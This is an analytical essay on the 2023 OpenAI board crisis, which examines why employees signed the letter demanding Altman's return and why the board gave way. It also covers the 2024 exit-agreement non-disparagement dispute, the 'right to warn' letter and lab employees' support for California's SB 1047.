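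The reason participants have given most consistently is that they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Sutskever said so under oath twice. At the trial in May 2026, he testified, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," as Observer reported. He also told the court, according to WIRED, that he had put his life into OpenAI and "simply cared for it". In his earlier deposition, he recalled the executives telling the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

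His testimony deserves some weight because it fits what he did. He voted to fire Altman two weeks before a share sale, which he would hardly have done if he mainly wanted to protect his equity. He was also still defending the dismissal in 2026, so it does not look as if he had changed his mind about Altman. Still, he remained a very large shareholder, and wanting to save the company is the most respectable motive he could have claimed.

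Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI. She told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to put safety first.

The fear of collapse overlapped with the other motives. Employees who cared about the share sale, the mission or keeping a team together all needed OpenAI to survive, so hundreds of people could agree that it had to survive even if their reasons differed.

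It is less certain that OpenAI would otherwise have collapsed. Sutskever testified that over the first weekend the board discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, whose leaders would have taken over both companies. He was "very unhappy" about this and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that he could not name. A merger might have preserved some of the work, but it would not have kept employees who were already preparing to follow Altman. Their readiness to leave was a large part of what made collapse likely, so the fear that drove people to sign was partly self-reinforcing.

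### Pressure to sign, and the Microsoft bluff

In early December 2023, after Altman had returned, Business Insider published less flattering accounts of the letter from current and former employees. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), one former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee described Microsoft as "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies and said that nobody wanted to work there. Another employee, speaking about motives, said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose millions. Some employees also said they had felt pressed to sign, as Sohail noted.

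Joining Microsoft also had a financial drawback. The company had promised to match everyone's pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for the equity they would lose. Microsoft's cost estimate included roughly enough to do so, so that employee may have been too pessimistic. But employees deciding on a Sunday night could not have seen the estimate.

The employees may have been bluffing about where they would go, or about leaving at all. DailyAI's account supports only the first possibility, since it describes staff as ready to quit but more interested in other AI startups than in Microsoft. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them, and Salesforce offered to match their pay. It made little difference to the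 board which employer its researchers left for.

These interviews cannot represent all 747 signatories. The published accounts of them quote a handful of anonymous people and give no total. Even if five signatories picked at random had all said they were bluffing, the true share could plausibly have been as low as 55 percent (at the usual 95 percent level of confidence). These people were not picked at random but had chosen to talk to a reporter after their side had won, when admitting to a bluff no longer carried any risk. The interviews do show that some signatories were reluctant or calculating, but the number is unknown.

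Two later accounts also describe pressure to sign. A commenter on Lovely's article wrote of personally knowing "a bunch of people" who did not fully support the letter but signed under "overwhelming pressure", and guessed that they were a minority. On the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024, Toner said employees had heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing or the destruction of the company, when there had always been others. She said some people were also afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics or had experienced it themselves. Toner had a personal interest in believing that her former staff had not freely rejected her, so her account alone should not settle the matter. But her description of the two options closely matches that of Lovely's source, who had signed the letter against her.

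The best-known person who refused to sign is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He agreed that the board should resign, according to Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #8*. But he objected to details of the letter, especially its failure to insist that the new board be independent, and he said there was pressure to sign. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. By his account, the company questioned him before the dismissal about his actions during the board crisis and, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, about his team's "loyalty to the company".

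Zvi treats Aschenbrenner's dismissal as a sign that people who did not sign could expect retaliation. He concludes that many must have signed to protect themselves, and that talk of "95% approval" is therefore meaningless. Aschenbrenner's case does not support this conclusion. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He denied it and said he was told that the decisive factor was a security memo he had sent to the board. Neither side said he was dismissed for not signing the letter. He was also dismissed in 2024, so nobody deciding whether to sign in November 2023 could have known about it.

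The pressure must also have grown as the signatures came in, because those who had not signed became much easier to notice. Their number fell from about 265 when the count stood at 505 to about 23 when it reached 747.

### Why the count cannot separate the motives

The 97 percent signature rate is weak evidence of why employees signed, because every motive on the list would make a high rate likely. Suppose that an employee devoted to Altman had a 99 percent chance of signing, and one who distrusted him but feared standing out had a 95 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but any similar pair would illustrate the point. An observer who thought the two descriptions equally likely for a given employee should, on learning that the employee signed, raise the probability of devotion only from 50 percent to 51. Seven hundred more signatures do not help, because each is equally weak evidence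 of its signatory's reasons.

Because 97 percent of the staff signed the letter, comparing signers with non-signers reveals little about why people signed. Only about two dozen people didn't sign, and some of them may have been asleep or on leave. The comparison would have been more informative if, for example, only 60 percent had signed.

The most useful evidence of whether staff supported the letter would be a private vote held at the same time. If 97 percent had signed in public and only 70 percent had backed the letter in secret, at least 27 percent of the staff would have signed something they did not support. Nobody held such a vote, and a survey now would mostly measure how people want to remember the letter.

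The order of signing might still be recoverable, since Google Docs normally keeps a history of changes. If pressure from managers mattered, teams should have signed in clusters soon after their bosses. Early signing by the people with the most equity would suggest that money mattered. But the longest-serving employees tended to have both the most equity and the closest ties to Altman, so no one could tell from the order alone whether they signed for money or out of friendship.

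Equity records could help show whether the prospect of selling shares in the December tender influenced signing. The best comparison would be between colleagues who joined a few weeks apart, where only the earlier one qualified to sell. They would have known Altman about equally well and felt much the same pressure. If those who could sell signed noticeably sooner, the sale would be the likeliest reason. The equity held by those who never signed would also help, but they were so few that only a very stark pattern would mean much. OpenAI presumably has most of these records and has little reason to release them.

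### Equity or the charter

The harshest reading of the letter is that its signatories chose their equity over the charter, OpenAI's statement of the principles meant to govern its work. Lovely quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the mission and the charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Employees had accepted those priorities when they took their equity. When the nonprofit's directors, whose job was to enforce those priorities, made a decision that threatened the equity, nearly all the employees demanded that the directors resign. Fortune (2023) similarly described each employee's choice as one between the original mission and "a lot of people getting rich", a phrase Altman had used earlier that year.

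The directors never gave anyone a safety reason for the firing to weigh against the money. They had not told the staff that Altman had misled the board about safety processes. Emmett Shear, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. An employee who took the charter very seriously could therefore find no evidence that firing Altman served it. The likely transfer of the whole research team to Microsoft was quite a good reason to think that it did not.

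This reply mostly succeeds against the accusation that staff knowingly traded safety for money, because nobody had shown them a safety argument to disregard. It is a weaker defence of their demands. The directors' silence justified demanding their evidence, and perhaps their resignations, but it did not justify assuming that there was no evidence. The signatories wanted Altman reinstated first. The inquiry came out of the settlement, and he had been back in his job for more than two weeks when WilmerHale began work.

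Aschenbrenner's position shows that an employee could oppose the board without accepting all of this, though holding it was evidently uncomfortable. Campbell, who did sign, came to share part of his worry. She testified that after the settlement she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported.

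## Why the threat to resign worked

Each OpenAI employee's best choice in November 2023 depended on what the others did. Resigning alone would have meant giving up a great deal and probably changing nothing, but staying would have been foolish if everyone else left. Microsoft's offer of jobs changed what everyone expected the others to do.

### A coordination problem

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. An employee holds profit participation units worth $2 million as long as everyone stays at OpenAI. The units lose value in proportion to the share of staff who leave, so they are worth $1 million if half go and nothing if all do. If she leaves, she gives up the units and gets equity from her new employer instead. (Real leavers kept some of their units, but the example is easier without that.) Salaries are the same everywhere. If x is the share of her colleagues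 who leave, and A is the value of the new equity in millions of dollars, she does better by leaving when

A > 2 × (1 − x), or equivalently x > 1 − A/2

Suppose the best she can get from a rival is $400,000. She should leave only if she expects more than 80 percent of her colleagues to leave. If everyone reasons this way, they all stay when they expect nobody to go, and they all leave when they expect everybody to go. Economists call both outcomes equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to act differently.

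Then Microsoft offers to match everyone's pay. The offer is nominally worth the full $2 million, but the promise is only verbal and she does not much want to work there, so she values it at $1.5 million. She should now leave if she expects more than 25 percent of her colleagues to go.

| Share of colleagues who leave | Her units if she stays | Best choice with a $400,000 offer | Best choice with a $1.5 million offer |
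|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0 million | Stay | Stay |
| 10% | $1.8 million | Stay | Stay |
| 50% | $1.0 million | Stay | Leave |
| 90% | $0.2 million | Leave | Leave |

Both outcomes are still stable after the offer, but it takes far less to tip the staff from staying to leaving.

The offer had to cover everyone to have this effect. If Microsoft had offered only 100 places, at most 13 percent of the staff could have used them. The units would still have been worth $1.74 million, so even the people with an invitation would have done better to stay. The offer also had to be public, because an employee with a private offer would not have known whether her colleagues could leave too. The letter's drafters gave every employee this information by writing that Microsoft had positions for all.

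The running count of signatures then gave people a way to estimate x. The first public count, 505, was about two thirds of the staff. Under the old offer, that would not have been enough even if every signatory meant it. Under the new one, our employee could assume half of them were bluffing and still expect a third of the company to leave, which was more than she needed.

Investors cared more about Altman and the research leaders than about the same number of other employees, so the example's straight-line fall in unit value understates the effect of losing them. If Altman's dismissal alone had cut the value of the employee's units to $1 million, Microsoft's $1.5 million would have been worth more than staying even if no colleague moved, and everyone staying would no longer have been a stable outcome. That is probably closer to how things looked on the Monday, when the press was already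 treating the share sale as lost.

This version also explains why the staff demanded Altman's return instead of just leaving. If he came back, their units would be worth $2 million again. Moving to Microsoft would get them $1.5 million, which was still better than staying at a shrinking OpenAI. So an employee could dislike the idea of working at Microsoft and still sincerely threaten to go there, because it was her second choice.

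### What the directors had to lose

The outside directors had no units, so this arithmetic did not apply to them. To influence them, the staff had to threaten the mission, and the directors had some reason to think the mission could survive without the company. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project. Under the charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission was a fair reading of the charter, though a very undiplomatic thing to say.

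The directors also saw a downside to keeping Altman. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported. If the chief executive misled the directors, they had little real authority over him. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the four who fired him had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports her testimony that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel with Microsoft that checked risky models, after Altman told the directors that the model did not need one. Sutskever had included the same episode in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only secondhand.

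Rough scores for the possible outcomes help explain why the directors gave way. Suppose a director had scored Altman staying dismissed, with most of the staff remaining, at 10. A settlement that brought him back under new directors might score 4, the staff scattering among many employers 3, and the staff regrouping under him at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them, 0.

Let q be the chance that most of the staff stay if the board holds firm. If the alternative is scattering, holding firm beats settling when

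10q + 3(1 − q) > 4

which is true whenever q is above about 14 percent. If the alternative is Microsoft, the condition becomes 10q > 4, and q must be above 40 percent. Microsoft's offer therefore raised the odds that the directors needed, and by making it easier to leave it lowered the odds that they had. Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" fits both effects.

The scores are invented and open to dispute. A director who thought that breaking up OpenAI would slow a dangerous race might have scored scattering at 6, and would not have settled to avoid it. But moving the whole team into an ordinary technology company, under the man the board had just fired for dishonesty, would score badly on almost any view of the mission.

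Microsoft, unlike Salesforce, could also make such a move work, because it supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology. Researchers who moved there could hope to continue much of the same work. Nadella had described Microsoft in a podcast as "below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that, when asked about this at the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology. He added that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the AI under development, saying, "It all just doesn't disappear."

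### The approach to Anthropic

For a few hours the directors may have had an outside option of their own, a merger with Anthropic that they discussed over the first weekend. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner telling the board about the proposal on a call, most likely on Saturday 18 November. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical difficulties that ended the talks. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive director, though he could not say whether anyone had argued for the merger.

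Toner disputed this when the transcript came out in 2025. In a reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the other directors as supportive. She did not deny that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed the talks at the trial, as reported in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer drew out the testimony just after asking about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the dismissal look like a gift to a rival. But Sutskever gave his account under oath and with plenty of hedging, while Toner's was a short social media post, so what each director wanted remains in dispute.

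Nobody has established what the practical difficulties were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they concerned the two companies' agreements with investors, and court exhibits make that plausible. Under its 2019 deal, Microsoft had approval rights over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. It had contributed 85 percent of the limited partners' money at that point, which gave it an effective veto, according to GeekWire. Microsoft seems very unlikely to have agreed to a merger, because Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing.

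The merger would have mattered to the bargaining because it would have let people the directors might trust continue the mission even if the staff left. It had failed by the time the letter appeared on Monday, so the directors could either settle or hope that the staff would stay.

### Weighing the other pressures

The letter was one of several pressures on the board that week, and some commentators give most of the credit to the other pressures. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says the dismissal failed because of the profit motive of investors, including Microsoft and Thrive. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, writes that the threat of a brain drain ended the affair, and that Nadella's job guarantee forced the board to act. These explanations lead to different predictions about when the board would give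 way and on what terms.

| Main cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' anger | The board gives way over the weekend, and investors get seats | The directors negotiated but refused on Sunday night. No investor got a seat. |
| Microsoft's power over computing and technology | The board gives way to Microsoft however many staff sign, and Microsoft gains formal control | The board held out until Tuesday. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. |
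| The defection of Murati and Sutskever | The board gives way on Monday morning | The other three directors held out for more than another day. |
| The board's failure to explain itself | People who know the reasons side with the board | Murati knew them and sided with Altman. |
| A mass threat to leave, with somewhere to go | The board gives way after both the offer and the signatures, on terms close to the letter's | It did, although D'Angelo stayed and Altman lost his board seat. |

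The best evidence that the threat to resign mattered comes from the weekend before it. By Sunday evening, investors were angry, four people had resigned and the largest shareholder wanted Altman back, but the directors still appointed Shear. These pressures were clearly not enough, though they were not negligible. When Murati told Altman that night that the board was set on his departure, he asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", according to Field. His account may be biased, but the directors had at least been discussing his return.

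Between Sunday night and Tuesday night, Microsoft announced its offer, nearly everyone signed the letter and Sutskever changed sides. The board settled within about two days. The offer and the letter came only hours apart, so their effects are almost impossible to separate by timing. They also depended on each other, because the signatories needed the offer to have somewhere to go together, and Nadella needed more than two famous hires to carry out his expensive idea.

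Investors and Microsoft mostly acted through the staff. Microsoft had approval rights over OpenAI's structure but no vote on who should run it. It could have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, but GeekWire's account of the court exhibits contains no such threat, and carrying it out would have wrecked Microsoft's own investment. Nadella instead offered the staff jobs. Thrive also had no vote, but its share sale gave the staff something to lose.

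Two private investors, Airbnb head Brian Chesky and venture capitalist Ron Conway, also seem to have mattered, though less obviously. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI*, reports that Altman first reacted to his dismissal by planning a new AI company with Brockman, and that Chesky and Conway helped talk him out of it. Chesky told Altman to be "willing to fight back at least a little more" and acted as a go-between with Shear, who was Chesky's friend. Altman later wrote that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without the two investors. He was thanking friends, so he probably exaggerated somewhat, but the staff could hardly have demanded his return if he had been raising money for a competitor.

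After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal. But Sutskever had written the memo that made the case against Altman, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence. Once both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, the directors could hardly publish the memo as proof without its author and main source contradicting them, or at least looking awkward.

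Many people regard the board's silence as the decisive mistake. The directors were able to explain themselves to Murati, who wrote in a message on Sunday night that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why Altman could not be chief executive. They gave the rest of the staff no comparable explanation, and McCauley testified that they were getting reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Some people may well have been willing to listen to the board. Toner said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that quite a lot of people had bad things to say about Altman but feared the consequences of saying them.

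An explanation would have worked much better early. In the employee's example, the directors needed to keep a little over 20 percent of the staff before Microsoft's offer, and more than 75 percent after it, to make staying worthwhile for everyone else. On Friday afternoon, a frank account of Altman's conduct might plausibly have won over a fifth of the company. By Monday, it would have had to win over more than three quarters, when people's savings were at stake and the two executives who knew the most opposed the board. By staying silent, the board probably lost its best chance to make the dismissal hold, and explaining itself on Monday would have been unlikely to save it.

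### Would a bluff have been enough?

The directors had to act on what they believed the staff would do, whether or not the staff intended to do it. Even if every signatory had secretly planned to stay, the board would have agreed to the same settlement that Tuesday if it thought there was a good chance they would leave.

The board had reason to suspect a bluff. Over the weekend OpenAI's executives had threatened to quit, but they stayed when the directors did not give in. A second threat from the same people would normally be less convincing, but this one had so many signatories that it could have worked even if most of them were bluffing. If losing a third of the staff, about 257 people, would have ruined the company, then 490 of the 747 signatories, nearly two in three, could have been bluffing and the threat would still have been fatal.

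The directors could not safely test whether employees would carry out the threat. They could have refused and waited, but in the coordination example an employee's willingness to leave depends on how many others she expects to go. Someone who signed only to put pressure on the board might have resigned a few days later after watching thirty colleagues do so. Refusing could therefore have led to a mass departure that nobody had planned, even if many signers were bluffing at first.

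Whether the staff really intended to leave would have mattered more if the crisis had lasted longer. If two weeks had passed without the threatened resignations, the directors would have learned that the staff were bluffing. Anyone who had moved to Microsoft by then would have found out whether it matched their equity. The staff won partly because the crisis ended sooner. The resignations of Pachocki, Sidor and Madry on the Friday also helped, because they showed that at least some senior people would leave without another job waiting.

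### What became of the board's power

On paper, the new directors had the same authority as the old ones, including the power to dismiss Altman again. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on the company's legal history, argues that rival centres of power began to form at OpenAI as early as 2019, while the nonprofit kept formal control. The events of November 2023 showed how strong those rival centres had become.

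Investors still wanted OpenAI's structure changed, even though the staff had just protected their money from the board. An investor putting in tens of billions of dollars would not want to rely on the staff rebelling in their favor a second time. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the structure. The lawyers were arguing for a restructuring and had reason to stress this, but investors also put conditions in their contracts. GeekWire reports that a round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

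*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the underlying conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both raise money from people who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians of a mission decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter argue that this risk to investors explains why Anthropic has a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians. Anthropic had described that provision two months before the OpenAI crisis, so investors could already see the danger, although the crisis must have made it more vivid.

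In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the capped-profit arrangement, under which the nonprofit would also have lost control of the business. In May 2025, after objections from former employees, charities and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company said the nonprofit would keep control. Altman told staff in a letter, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", which suggests that investors cared more about the cap on their returns than about who could formally appoint directors.

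Microsoft also had to consent, and it bargained over the terms. Its adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. The deal, which closed on 28 October 2025, removed the nonprofit board's unusual power to end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 regardless.

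David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2025 and in a 2023 deal with Microsoft without properly assessing what it got in return. Schizer was a paid expert and testified on the assumption that Musk's version of the facts was right. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. But a charity can hold a stake that large and still have sold its control for too little, so the lawyer's answer did not really address Schizer's point.

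The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions that preserve some of the old board's powers. On safety and security, the company's directors may not weigh shareholders' returns against the mission. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. The nonprofit also keeps control of the company despite its minority stake, as Bret Taylor told the court (California Insider).

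These powers are real, and more explicit on safety than those the directors had in 2023, but the people who hold them are in a very different position. According to Courthouse News, seven of the nonprofit's eight board members at the time of the trial, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

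## The 2024 dispute over exit agreements and the right to criticise

In November 2023, OpenAI employees' profit participation units gave them a shared reason to object to the board's decision. The units also gave an employee who left alone a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI decided whether she could keep them and whether she could ever sell them. Until May 2024, the company used that power to stop former staff from criticising it.

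The practice became public during a series of resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned in April 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, followed in May, and several colleagues also left that spring. They left individually and made no joint demand. Former employees can often criticise a company more freely than current ones, but OpenAI's exit agreements were designed to prevent such criticism.

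### What departing staff had to sign

New employees signed papers that required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested units they had already earned. Few people seem to have given this term much thought. In a general release, the two sides usually just give up their legal claims against each other, so even a careful reader could have taken it for a formality.

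The release that leavers received was much broader. The news site Vox revealed it, and Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduced the central passage of Vox's report. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity. In return for a signature, OpenAI offered leavers only the right to keep pay they had already earned.

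Departing employees also had little time to decide whether to sign. In at least two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then replaced its warning that it might cancel his units with a statement that, without a signature, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He could then have kept units worth millions on paper but been unable to sell them. OpenAI could also still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

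The founding documents of the company that held the equity went further, giving OpenAI discretion to cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and to choose who could sell in a tender. Current staff therefore also risked losing their equity or the chance to sell it.

The secrecy probably mattered nearly as much as the money. Staff in 2023 could follow a public count of signatures, but someone leaving in early 2024 could not find out how many people had refused to sign, or what had happened to them, because those who had signed could not discuss it. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but a leaver with $2 million of units who saw even a one in ten chance of cancellation faced an expected loss of $200,000 if she refused to sign. Refusing kept her free to criticise the company, which mostly benefited other people.

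Kokotajlo refused anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

The agreements' effect on criticism is easy to overstate. Beth Barnes signed one when she left OpenAI, and later founded METR, a third-party evaluator of labs' models. She said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, people held back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, because labs could informally make life harder for them or their friends, and because researchers wanted to look neutral. But Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity by the end of 2023, so she had much less to lose than most people who left.

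### How OpenAI backed down

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai".

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the documents. Gizmodo noted that they suggested Altman did know about the threat to vested units, because he and other senior executives had signed them. Altman's signature was on the equity company's founding documents, dated April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the threat. An executive can sign a long legal document without reading it, so the signatures do not prove that Altman lied, but they make his apology less convincing.

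OpenAI made its main concession that same day. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless those were mutual. It then began emailing former staff.

The emails were less complete than the announcement. Some said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to ask for permission to say publicly that OpenAI had released him. OpenAI also did not at first rule out excluding people from share sales. It said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that it did not "expect" this to change. When CNBC reported on the matter in June,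 a former employee who had asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from a tender was still waiting for an answer.

Publicity was the immediate cause of OpenAI's retreat. The company had used the equity clause since 2019 and dropped it within five days of the first article. Kokotajlo credits public pressure or media coverage, as do Sayidali and colleagues. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. If so, some correction may already have been under way, but OpenAI was still pressing departing employees to sign that spring and had not yet told former employees that they were free to speak.

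The journalists depended on former staff, who gave them the documents and their own correspondence with OpenAI. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped because it left him free to speak openly about why he had resigned. If everyone had signed and kept to the terms, the journalists would have had very little to print.

The role of current staff is harder to judge. The news caused an uproar inside OpenAI, and one person who resigned soon afterwards wrote in the company's Slack that their trust in the leadership had been "completely broken". All current staff would eventually leave, so the threat affected them too. It also endangered recruitment, since candidates would value their units less if they knew the company could cancel them at will. But there is no sign that current staff sent a joint demand or threatened to leave. Management may have expected trouble from them and acted before it came.

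Legal risk probably made the concession easier. Lawyers later advised Barnes that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The National Labor Relations Board had also ruled in 2023 against separation agreements that broadly ban criticism, although its decision concerned workers' right to organise and might not have covered all of OpenAI's staff. These weaknesses help explain why OpenAI gave in so fast, but not the timing, since they existed well before May 2024 and had not stopped OpenAI from using the agreements. In the rule p × L > C, C was tiny because OpenAI was giving up a threat that it said it had never carried out and might have been unable to enforce in court.

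### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former lab employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

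The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

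Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing he wanted to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

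The fourth request drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in some form but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He argued that lab employees had long been free to voice worries about AI in public because their colleagues trusted them with secrets. If they lost that trust, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into discussions about launches even though they knew she might delay one.

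Achiam had a point about the wording. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first once a company had one. Until a company had such a process, however, staff were to "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public", and each employee would have to decide alone what justified doing so. His objection has little bearing on the other three requests, and OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request in May.

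The letter contained no threat, and none of the signatories offered to resign if the companies refused. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and Google declined to comment. Lawmakers took more notice, and two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of a bill to regulate frontier AI with three paragraphs from the letter. The letter gave the committee a good argument for the bill but did not start the legislation, which the state Senate had already passed by 32 votes to 1.

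### The employees who supported SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, assess each model for the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have made it illegal for them to stop employees from reporting violations to the state's attorney general, or to punish those who did. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation.

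On 9 September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign California's AI bill, current and former lab employees published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted about 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon pose "severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms.

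Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories and quoted a breakdown from the San Francisco Standard. Only 37 worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About two thirds were therefore not rebelling against a current employer. Some were former employees, and others worked at Anthropic, which thought the bill good on balance, or at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported it.

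Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the employees or the whistleblower clause.

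Support from lab employees was evidently not enough to prevent the veto of SB 1047, and it was only a small part of the campaign for the bill. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) listed the employees alongside unions, Hollywood artists, academics and more than 4,000 people who had called the governor's office.

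| | November letter (2023) | Right to warn (June 2024) | SB 1047 statement (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 747 | 13 | About 120 |
| Current OpenAI staff among them | Nearly everyone | 4, all anonymous | 15 |
| Who had to act | OpenAI's board | AI companies | The governor |
| Threat | To resign and join Microsoft | None | None |
| Result | Altman returned within two days | General replies, and attention from lawmakers | Veto |

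Fifteen people made up about 2 percent of the staff OpenAI had at the time of the November letter, though a larger share may have cared about safety rules. Unlike in 2023, employees who signed were publicly contradicting their own management, had no savings to protect by signing, and had just been reminded how OpenAI had treated critics.

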